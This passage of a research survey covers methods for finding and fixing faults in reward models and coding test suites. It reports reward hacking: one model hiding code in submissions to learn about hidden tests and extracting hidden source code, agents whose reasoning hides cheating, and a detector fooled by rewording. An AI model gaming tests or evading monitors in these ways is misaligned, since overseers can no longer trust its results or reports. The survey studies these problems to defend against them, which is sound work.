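Checking whether an input causes a failure takes almost no effort when a simulator can do it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used simulators to measure how much a directed search can reduce the testing needed to find failures. They tested trained agents rather than reward functions. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, while another controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell.

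The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes when it started from random positions. It was trained for about 300,000 episodes, and testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

A network could learn to predict which starting positions lead to a fall, but it needs examples of falls, and the finished agent rarely falls. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on episodes from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell often. They then drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median search found a driving failure in 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and a humanoid fall in 33 instead of 110,000. Including the time spent training the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving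 and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

They also tried rerunning the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This often found falls with much less computation than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those positions.

A search that picks dangerous situations will overstate how often the agent fails. Importance sampling can correct for this. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of failure from situation x. The tester draws ordinary situations at random, keeps each one with probability √f(x), and runs the agent on the ones kept. Each failure counts as Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over ordinary situations.

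Suppose the predictor correctly gives 1% of tracks a failure probability of 0.01 and the rest one in a million. Then √f is 0.1 on the risky tracks and 0.001 on the others, so Z = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. About half of the tracks kept are risky, so the car crashes in about 0.5% of test episodes, 50 times as often as in ordinary driving. Each crash on a risky track is weighted by 0.00199/0.1, or about 0.02, which brings the estimate back to the true rate of about 0.0001.

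With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. The reduction is much smaller than for finding a single failure because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure, including those that are hard to find. If the finished agent fails in ways its weaker versions never did, the predictor may miss them. The researchers suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

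### Edits that should not change the verdict

Reward models for chatbots can't be checked against a simulator. One alternative is to edit a pair of responses that people have already judged, in a way that shouldn't affect which is better. If the reward model changes its ranking, it must be wrong about the pair either before or after the edit.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of edit to the comparisons in RewardBench. Some wrap the text in a template, such as by adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos or paraphrasing, and a few are specific to a subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Even a harmless edit can make a response slightly worse, so the test usually edits both responses and checks only whether their ranking stays the same.

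Ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench all lost accuracy when the benchmark's examples were edited, and in many cases an edit pushed them below the 50% expected from guessing. One edit exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics questions, where the correct response always presents the final answer in one format and the incorrect response in another. Swapping the formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 edits.

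Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. For a response that people scored s, training minimised

(r̂(x, y) − s)² + α(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. A language model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the paraphrases. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| RewardBench category | Standard training, original pairs | Standard training, edited pairs | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, edited pairs |
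|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The paper highlights that the training roughly halved the loss of accuracy on hard chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that reduction came from the new model's lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the edited pairs. More encouragingly, training on paraphrases also helped with quite different edits. On reasoning, the average loss from the other edits fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, although the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly.

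The new reward model also chose better responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the new model's picks won up to 59% of comparisons against the standard model's. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so the judge and the new reward model may share some preferences.

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a response, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. More importantly, these tests detect inconsistency, and a reward model can be consistently wrong. One that always favours the longer response will still favour it after someone adds typos to both. The test designers also chose the edits without a particular reward model in mind, so the tests cover only the weaknesses the designers thought of.

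### Using the reward model to guide the writing

A reward model's own scores can guide the search toward its particular weaknesses. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* with a method called REFORM, which looks for clearly good responses that the reward model scores low and clearly bad responses that it scores high.

To find a good response with a low score, REFORM uses a language model trained to write the kind of response people preferred. At each step it takes the model's five most likely next tokens and chooses the one that gives the text so far the lowest score, with an extra term intended to keep the writing fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and chooses the token that gives the highest score. REFORM counts each response as good or bad according to which model wrote it,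 so no person has to label it.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on reward models built from Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used two collections of human comparisons, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 pairs) and PKU Beavertails (about 75,000). Among good responses, REFORM found faults more often than random edits or asking a language model to vary features that might matter. Among bad responses, it did about as well as these methods. Considering ten word-pieces at each step instead of five exposed more faults among the bad responses but made the text less readable.

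To repair a reward model, they took the 5% of training pairs it had learned best and generated a variant of each response. They then retrained the model from scratch on the original data plus the variants that reversed the model's ranking. The reported datasets grew by 10%, which is exactly two variants per selected pair, so either every variant reversed the ranking or the figures include some that did not.

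On unedited test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on Beavertails. With 512 test pairs in each, these drops are weak evidence of a real decline. On average, the retrained models handled padding, repetition and misspellings better, but capitalised harmful words slightly worse. Retraining from scratch seems to matter, because when the researchers instead fine-tuned the existing Beavertails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

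REFORM's weak point is its labels, because choosing each word to lower the reward model's score may also make the response worse. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a prank involving a shampoo bottle, and REFORM produces a rambling, misspelt refusal. The method labels this refusal a good response that should score higher than a suggestion that might cause an allergic reaction. A grader who considers only harm would agree, but one who also cares about usefulness and legibility might agree with the reward model's ranking instead. The researchers used GPT-4 and Gemini to check that variants kept their class, but this check also measured only harmfulness.

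### Disagreement between reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models on different data or with different random seeds, and send people the pairs on which the models disagree most. But this may not find faults efficiently. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

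In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller reward models on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter target model, using different random seeds. On a language model's ordinary responses, the gap between the two smaller models' scores had almost no correlation with the target reward (−0.05). On responses from a policy trained to widen the gap, the correlation was −0.70. Small disagreements seem to be mostly noise, while large ones usually indicate a bad response. Large disagreements are rare in ordinary samples, so a tester has to search for them.

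Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, trains a policy to do this. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under test and R₂ the score from a second one. For each response, the policy's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The threshold is the average score of the starting language model's responses to the same prompt. C is set so that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one that reaches it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which give a low score from the second model far more weight than a high score from the first. They keep a response only if the disagreement is also at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary responses.

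The first test of Adv-RM used the 70-billion-parameter model as the target. A response counted as a success only if the reward model under test gave it an above-average score and the target scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. With four attempts per prompt, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Training a policy on the reward model for three times the usual number of steps succeeded on 1.3%. In a similar test on training prompts, the success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

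### Who is right about a found case?

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench. They had no target to query, so they asked judges whether each response found by the search was worse than an ordinary one that the reward model had scored lower. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judges agreed that it was worse.

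| Reward model under test | Human graders | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

One of the three reward models gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third scored text without punctuation too highly. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another.

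According to human graders, the same method clearly succeeds on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, but according to Llama 405B it mostly fails. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses fooled Llama 405B too. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because an attack counted as a success only if the language-model judge preferred the ordinary response in both presentation orders, so an inconsistent judge lowers the success rate. The disagreement is even worse for weaker attacks. Replacing words with synonyms fooled the Skywork model 20% of the time according to people, 56% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 2% according to Llama 405B. The human figures are also uncertain, because they come from four graders and about 50 examples per method.

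If a question has a known correct answer, no judge is needed to label the responses. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases in language models used as judges and checks these biases on such questions, drawn from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The labels are more reliable, but this approach can't determine whether a reply to a grieving user is tactful.

People may also be able to judge a pattern instead of individual cases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, then filters them using altered versions of the responses. From 50 pairs, it identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A person can decide fairly quickly whether prestigious-sounding language deserves extra reward, and that one decision applies to many inputs. But a broad statement can be wrong in some cases,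 since elaboration that is redundant for an expert may help a beginner.

### Retraining on the finds

Adv-RM needs no human labels for retraining either. It pairs each response the search finds with an ordinary response that the reward model scored high relative to other ordinary responses, and labels the ordinary one as better. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

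Language models trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on standard ones. Their best results were only slightly better, so the main benefit is that training is less likely to go wrong if it runs too long. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a tester looking only at benchmark accuracy would probably have missed most of the improvement. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

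Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar to one another. A policy trained to search for weaknesses will tend to return to one it has already exploited, so a thousand successes may represent only a few distinct faults.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead uses the exploits it finds to train a separate detector. One policy learns to exploit a frozen reward model, and the detector learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Later training gives less reward to responses that the detector flags. This requires white-box access to the reward model, whereas Adv-RM's search needs only the reward model's scores.

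### Faults that every reward model shares

If every reward model overvalues the same response, they won't disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of their scores can reveal such a fault without outside information or further assumptions. Suppose five reward models all give confident answers one point too many. They would produce exactly the same scores if confident answers really deserved the extra point, so the scores can't show whether the models are wrong.

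The paper also shows why agreement can be misleading. Suppose J reward models each have an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of their scores has an error variance of

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while the expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from that average, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five reward models and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 makes the group look more reliable because disagreement falls from 0.80 to 0.16, but the error variance rises from 0.20 to 0.84.

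Experiments with language models give some idea of how often different models make the same error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered 198 difficult science questions. On six, all four gave the same answer, which didn't match the official one. Two of those official answers were doubtful, which leaves four clear shared errors, or 2%. There were none on 530 mathematics problems. Reward models trained on similar human comparisons may share more errors than these models did.

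*Wrong Together* (2026) studies a related problem, in which language models simulate people's answers. Disagreement between the models predicted their errors fairly well. But sending the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement to people lowered the error rate only from 63.7% to 54.8% among the remaining comparisons that the researchers' test could resolve. Disagreement helped the researchers decide what to check first, but low disagreement didn't show that the models were right.

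Some searches can find faults that all the reward models share, because they don't rely on comparing one model with another. An edit that reverses a ranking reveals an inconsistency even if every reward model makes the same mistake. REFORM relies on the origin of a response, so it could also find a shared fault. To find faults that both methods miss, people have to judge some of the cases on which the reward models agree.

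These outside judgements also contain errors. If the tester measures every reward model against the same noisy judge, the judge's mistakes look like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two judges whose mistakes are independent, such as a program that checks answers and a separate language model. The tester calculates each reward model's errors twice, once against each judge, and takes the covariance between the two sets. The judges' independent mistakes cancel, leaving an estimate of the size of the real shared error. This doesn't identify the inputs responsible, and two judges with the same bias would still hide the shared error.

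### Inputs that no policy would produce

A search may also find faults that don't matter. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a trained policy stays close to its starting point, so a reward model that tolerates garbled text won't lead to garbled answers unless the starting policy already writes them. They make this argument to defend their repaired reward model. By the same reasoning, many of the faults REFORM finds would probably never come up in training, though they could still matter when a reward model ranks text written by people.

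Adv-RM's results partly support the same objection. Training a policy on the reward model alone, even for three times the usual number of steps, produced very few severe failures, while a policy trained to search for disagreement produced them on every test prompt. The failures found by searching are therefore not typical of what ordinary training reaches early on. But repairing them allowed later training to continue for longer without losing quality, which suggests they are related to the faults that ordinary training exploits. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter language models, and other models judged the results.

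Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing every test from the agent's ordinary range of situations and correcting for the search when they estimated the failure rate. This is harder for language, because almost every response is rare. A tester has to estimate how often the policy produces responses with the same fault, such as repeating the prompt, and use that rate to judge how much optimisation is safe.

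### Repairs that move the fault

Correcting a known fault in a reward may push the policy towards another. Reward models often overvalue long answers, and a common correction is to subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter language model, with four random seeds for each setting. The model's answers became shorter but more confident, and its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while staying the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

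Length and confidence can both raise the reward model's score. Penalising length makes confidence a relatively easier way to score well, so the policy shifts towards confident responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish this outcome from a successful repair, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. The repaired reward may look right on all of them and still lead a policy to responses that the set doesn't represent. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none had been published with the evidence needed to rule this out.

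The same objection applies to repairs based on adversarial test cases. *RewardExplainer* reports that fine-tuning on the biases it found improved three reward models on two tests of bias, while largely preserving their general ability. Because those tests are fixed, the improvement doesn't show how a policy trained on the repaired models would behave. Pathmanathan and Huang did train policies on one of their repaired reward models. The policies gave less harmful answers, according to Gemini, but scored slightly lower on some measures of diversity.

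To check a repair, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward and measuring how their responses change. The measurements should cover correctness and also features that the repair didn't target, such as confidence and flattery. Bukharin and colleagues came fairly close to this, because they trained new policies on their repaired reward models and tracked quality and length. They also searched the repaired models again, and the search eventually failed. But each round used the same kind of search, so the models may still have faults that it can't find.

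## When the reward is a set of tests or a grader

In coding tasks, the reward is usually 1 if a program passes a fixed set of tests, known as a test suite, and 0 if it doesn't. The suite is the candidate reward, and the target is correctness, meaning that the program does what the task asks on every valid input. A suite of ten tests tries only ten inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on others.

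A test suite can fail a correct program (a false rejection) or pass an incorrect one (a false pass). Both errors occur in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that takes its tasks from problems reported in open-source Python projects. Its tests come from the developers' fixes, and the model being graded doesn't see them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task involving pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A model that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails.

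*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false pass in Django, a web framework. The task was to give a database password to another program using a method that accepts only text, so a correct solution must convert the password to text first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, and 25 submissions passed without the conversion.

False rejections mainly waste training. If a suite rejects every correct solution to a task, all attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If it accepts only solutions that use a name missing from the task description, training rewards guessing or remembering that name. False passes are more harmful because they reward wrong programs, which training then makes more likely.

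The type of grader affects which error is more common. A mathematics grader that compares text may reject 1/e² − 1/6 because its answer key has the same number written as (6 − e²)/(6e²). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that false rejections are particularly common with such graders, while language models used as graders tend to give credit for wrong solutions.

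### Random errors and repeatable ones

Training can tolerate many grading errors if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. At each training step the model made several attempts at a problem, and with probability p the researchers reversed all the test results for those attempts. They evaluated the model on other problems, without reversing any results.

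Without errors, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points. At 40% the score dropped sharply. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

This works because training compares each attempt with the others in its group. Reversing a whole group reverses its update, so the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, ignoring the algorithm's limits on large updates. With p = 0.2, the average update is 60% as large and still in the right direction. Errors that hit each attempt separately seem to do more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86, though with only two runs per setting.

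If a grader errs at random, a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time. With a 20% error rate, correct programs still score higher on average, at 0.8 versus 0.2 for wrong ones. But the Django test accepts code without the conversion every time, so a policy can learn to leave it out. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model such persistent errors. They also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the two graders differ in both how often they err and the kinds of errors they make.

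### False passes on hard tasks

Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts at a task are false passes and 30% are honest passes. Then about 3% of its passes are false (1 in 31). If the false-pass rate stays at 1% but only 0.1% of attempts are honest passes, about 91% of passes are false (10 in 11). In general, the false share of passes is f/(f + h), where f is the false-pass rate and h is the honest-pass rate.

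| Honest pass rate | False share of passes if f is 1% | Highest f that keeps the false share below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.011% |

If there are no false rejections, the grader is right about 99% of attempts in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show that most of the passes on the hardest task are false.

Training on that task would mostly teach the policy to pass falsely. Under the usual KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy raises false passes on the hardest task from 1% of all responses to about 91%, while on the easiest task about 97% of responses are correct. With the same grader, what the policy learns depends on how often it can succeed honestly.

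The false-pass rate may change as tasks get harder. A complicated program is less likely to pass by accident, which would lower the rate. But an agent that can't find an honest solution may look for a loophole more often.

Real false-pass rates can be much higher than 1%. Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. They added tests for relevant lines of code that the original suites never ran, then had a language model write incorrect solutions that still passed and added tests to catch those. Of 11,041 passing submissions from the 30 leading agents, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

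That agent passed wrongly on 16.6% of the tasks. If it passed wrongly at the same rate on a set of tasks where it correctly solves only 10%, 62% of its passes would be false. The team also found that SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, needed stronger tests about as often as Verified did, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

Some of the rejected submissions may have been correct, because language models wrote the new tests and voted on which solutions were wrong. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), had people check a sample of suspicious submissions and estimated that 11% of passing submissions were wrong. The two studies covered different agents, so the gap between 11% and 20% may reflect the agents as well as the methods.

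### Auditing the suites

OpenAI looked mainly for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as the name of the pylint function. In 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

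The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, which works well for finding false rejections but poorly for finding false passes, because a problem whose weak tests let o3 through on every attempt wouldn't have been in the audit.

The audit also shows how a model can pass a test that rejects most correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly specified in the problem description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A higher score on such problems shows better memory of published code, which the benchmark isn't meant to measure.

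In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%).

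The reviewers found overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, as well as tests that covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose insufficient coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. The agents may therefore be worse at noticing false passes than false rejections, which is a concern if developers use them to check training tasks.

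The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and copying could each explain some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

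### Eleven hours or 270

Deliberate cheating can make a score almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

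| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also notes that how the instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might score differently with a different prompt.

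During training, a developer has to make the same decision about every suspicious pass, usually without a person reading the attempt. A reward of 1 encourages the exploit, but the developer can assign 0 only if they can detect it.

### Teaching a model to write better tests

A useful test has to accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns these two requirements into rewards for a model that learns to write tests as well as programs. Each test is an input and its expected output. A test is sound if a trusted reference program gives that output. It is adversarial towards a wrong program if it is sound and that program gives a different output, crashes or runs out of time.

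One task gives the score of a football match at several moments and asks for the greatest number of times it could have been level. The test the model wrote for a faulty program gives the scores 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3, in that order. The correct answer is 4, counting 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3. The program answered 5 because it counted 2–2 twice, once at the end of one interval and again at the start of the next.

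If only adversarial tests are rewarded, a weak model almost never earns a reward at first because it rarely writes one. But rewarding soundness alone encourages trivial tests that any program would pass. Xu and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The model is first rewarded for any sound test that isn't copied from the task description. Once about 75% of its tests succeed, it is rewarded only if the test also makes a wrong program that the model recently wrote fail. These programs change as the model improves, so its tests continue to target its current mistakes.

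The researchers used the tests to choose between programs. The model wrote 16 or 32 programs for each problem and one test for each program, ran every program on all the tests and kept the one that passed the most. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved without help from any published tests. TACO and LiveCodeBench are collections of programming problems.

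| Training | TACO: one attempt | TACO: chosen by reward model | TACO: chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench: one attempt | LiveCodeBench: chosen by reward model | LiveCodeBench: chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 24.9 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| Fixed examples | 18.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| Two-stage | 24.1 | 31.1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 48.8 |

Before training, the model's own tests were much worse than a general reward model at picking programs on TACO, but after two-stage training they were better on both collections. The gain was proportionally largest on difficult problems. On TACO's second-hardest level, choosing by tests raised the share of problems solved from 10.6% to 25.3%, while on the easiest level the share rose from 46.1% to 58.9%.

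Learning to write programs didn't by itself teach the model to write useful tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on programming scored 11.2% on TACO, and using its tests to choose among its programs raised that only to 11.9%. The same model trained only on writing tests wrote worse programs, scoring 7.9%, but using its tests to choose among them raised the score to 15.4%.

The paper also gives a bound on how often this method chooses a wrong program. Let α be the share of tests with an incorrect expected output, and δ the share that are sound and defeat a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to defeat. Each test changes the lead of a correct program over that wrong one by at most 1, and on average raises it by at least δ − α. With N programs and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is then at most

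(N − 1) e^(−K(δ − α)²/2),

provided δ is greater than α and at least one of the programs is correct. For 16 programs and δ − α = 0.3, about 127 tests bring the bound down to 5%. With the 16 tests used on TACO, the bound is above 1 unless δ − α exceeds 0.58, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. On very hard tasks all the programs may be wrong, and no choice between them will help.

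The results also do not show what happens when generated tests become the reward for writing programs, because the team rewarded programs using only the original suites. The second stage treats a program as wrong only if it fails an original test, so it never targets wrong programs that pass the original suite. The method in *SWE-ABS* does target them, by deliberately generating wrong solutions that pass. Both methods need a reference solution, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

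### Flagging suspicious passes

A developer can also look for signs of cheating in the record of an agent's actions. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network of 14 million parameters to do this on a laptop. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a set of recordings of agents doing command-line tasks. Some of the agents were told to cheat the automatic check. The dataset's creators had removed those instructions from the recordings and rewritten the agents' messages to hide explicit references to cheating.

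With the alarm threshold set so that 5% of legitimate attempts triggered it, the network caught 83% of the cheating. On a smaller test set that left out agents that had been told to cheat and didn't, the network caught 91%, while GPT-5.4, reading the same kind of recording, caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the network costs about a ten-thousandth as much per recording as GPT-5.4, although they didn't measure the cost directly.

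Even a good detector leaves many false passes on hard tasks. Suppose it removes 83% of false passes and 5% of honest ones. If 91% of passes were false to begin with, 64% of the remaining passes are false. If only 3% were false to begin with, fewer than 1% of the remaining passes are false, but about two-thirds of the passes the detector removes are honest.

These calculations also assume that all false passes involve cheating. Forgetting to convert a password to text is an ordinary mistake, and nothing in the record of the programmer's work would look suspicious. A detector trained on exploits would probably miss it, so stronger tests are still needed.

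The network relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed this text and left only the commands and their results, it caught 9% of the cheating instead of 83%. A version trained without the text caught 23%. When the reasoning was rewritten in neutral language, the network missed 7 of 30 cheats it had previously caught. In an artificial sequence built to look innocent, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.003 to 0.877. The researchers acknowledge this fragility. It makes the network risky to add to a training reward, because the policy could learn to evade it.

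### Training on a reward known to be wrong

The agents in Terminal-Wrench were told to cheat, but agents that learn to cheat from their reward may not mention it in their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this by training copies of the same language model on either a true reward or a deliberately misspecified one. For coding, the true reward was 1 if a program passed all ten tests, and the misspecified reward was 1 only if it passed at least one test and failed at least one. A second task was to answer within a word limit, and the misspecified reward favoured answers over the limit. A third was to score two equally good responses, and the misspecified reward rewarded favouring responses from one company's model.

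Across three language models and three tasks, the wrong behaviour appeared in 5% of outputs after training on the true reward and in 87% after training on the misspecified one. For coding, the rates were 11–15% and 59–67%. Some of the wrong behaviour under the true reward consists of genuine attempts that failed, since a program that passes nine tests out of ten also counts as wrong behaviour.

The coding reward in this experiment gives nothing for a correct program, which makes it a harsher test than an ordinary weak suite, which rewards correct programs along with some wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to satisfy a faulty reward, but not how quickly they would learn to do so with a weak suite.

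The models' reasoning rarely revealed the wrong behaviour. A second language model, given the task and the reasoning, flagged only 18% of the outputs that showed it. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit, then wrote answers up to three times as long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Detection rates measured on agents told to cheat may therefore overstate how often cheating would be detected in agents that learned it in training.

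Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more revealing without knowing the true reward. They saved outputs and their rewards throughout a training run, then showed another language model examples from the five prompts on which rewards had varied most. This model proposed eight descriptions of what earned a high reward, and the researchers kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. They then repeated the training with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts, while teaching the model to produce the same reasoning without it. One model wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor flagged 85% of wrong outputs, up from 18%.

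The wrong behaviour fell only from 87% to 79%, because the reward still encouraged it. But the description is useful even without the second training run. For the coding task, one description was that the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. A developer who read that could fix the tests before training again.

The method also caused false alarms. In the task of scoring two equally good responses, the true reward was described as favoring scores as close to a tie as possible, regardless of quality. This description was accurate for the dataset, where people had liked both responses equally, but the monitor flagged models that had learned exactly what the researchers intended.

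## What finite questioning can prove and what it cannot

A finite list of questions about a reward function checks only the cases on the list, unless the tester already knows something about how the function is built. With enough of that knowledge, a few answers can prove much more. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) shows this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

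### Each question cuts the space in half

Suppose an agent can choose among three options, written as the amounts they contain of two features: a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 3). The target gives the features weights of 2 and 1, so a scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, while b and c score 3 each. The tester doesn't know the agent's weights, w₁ and w₂, but can ask the agent which of two options it prefers.

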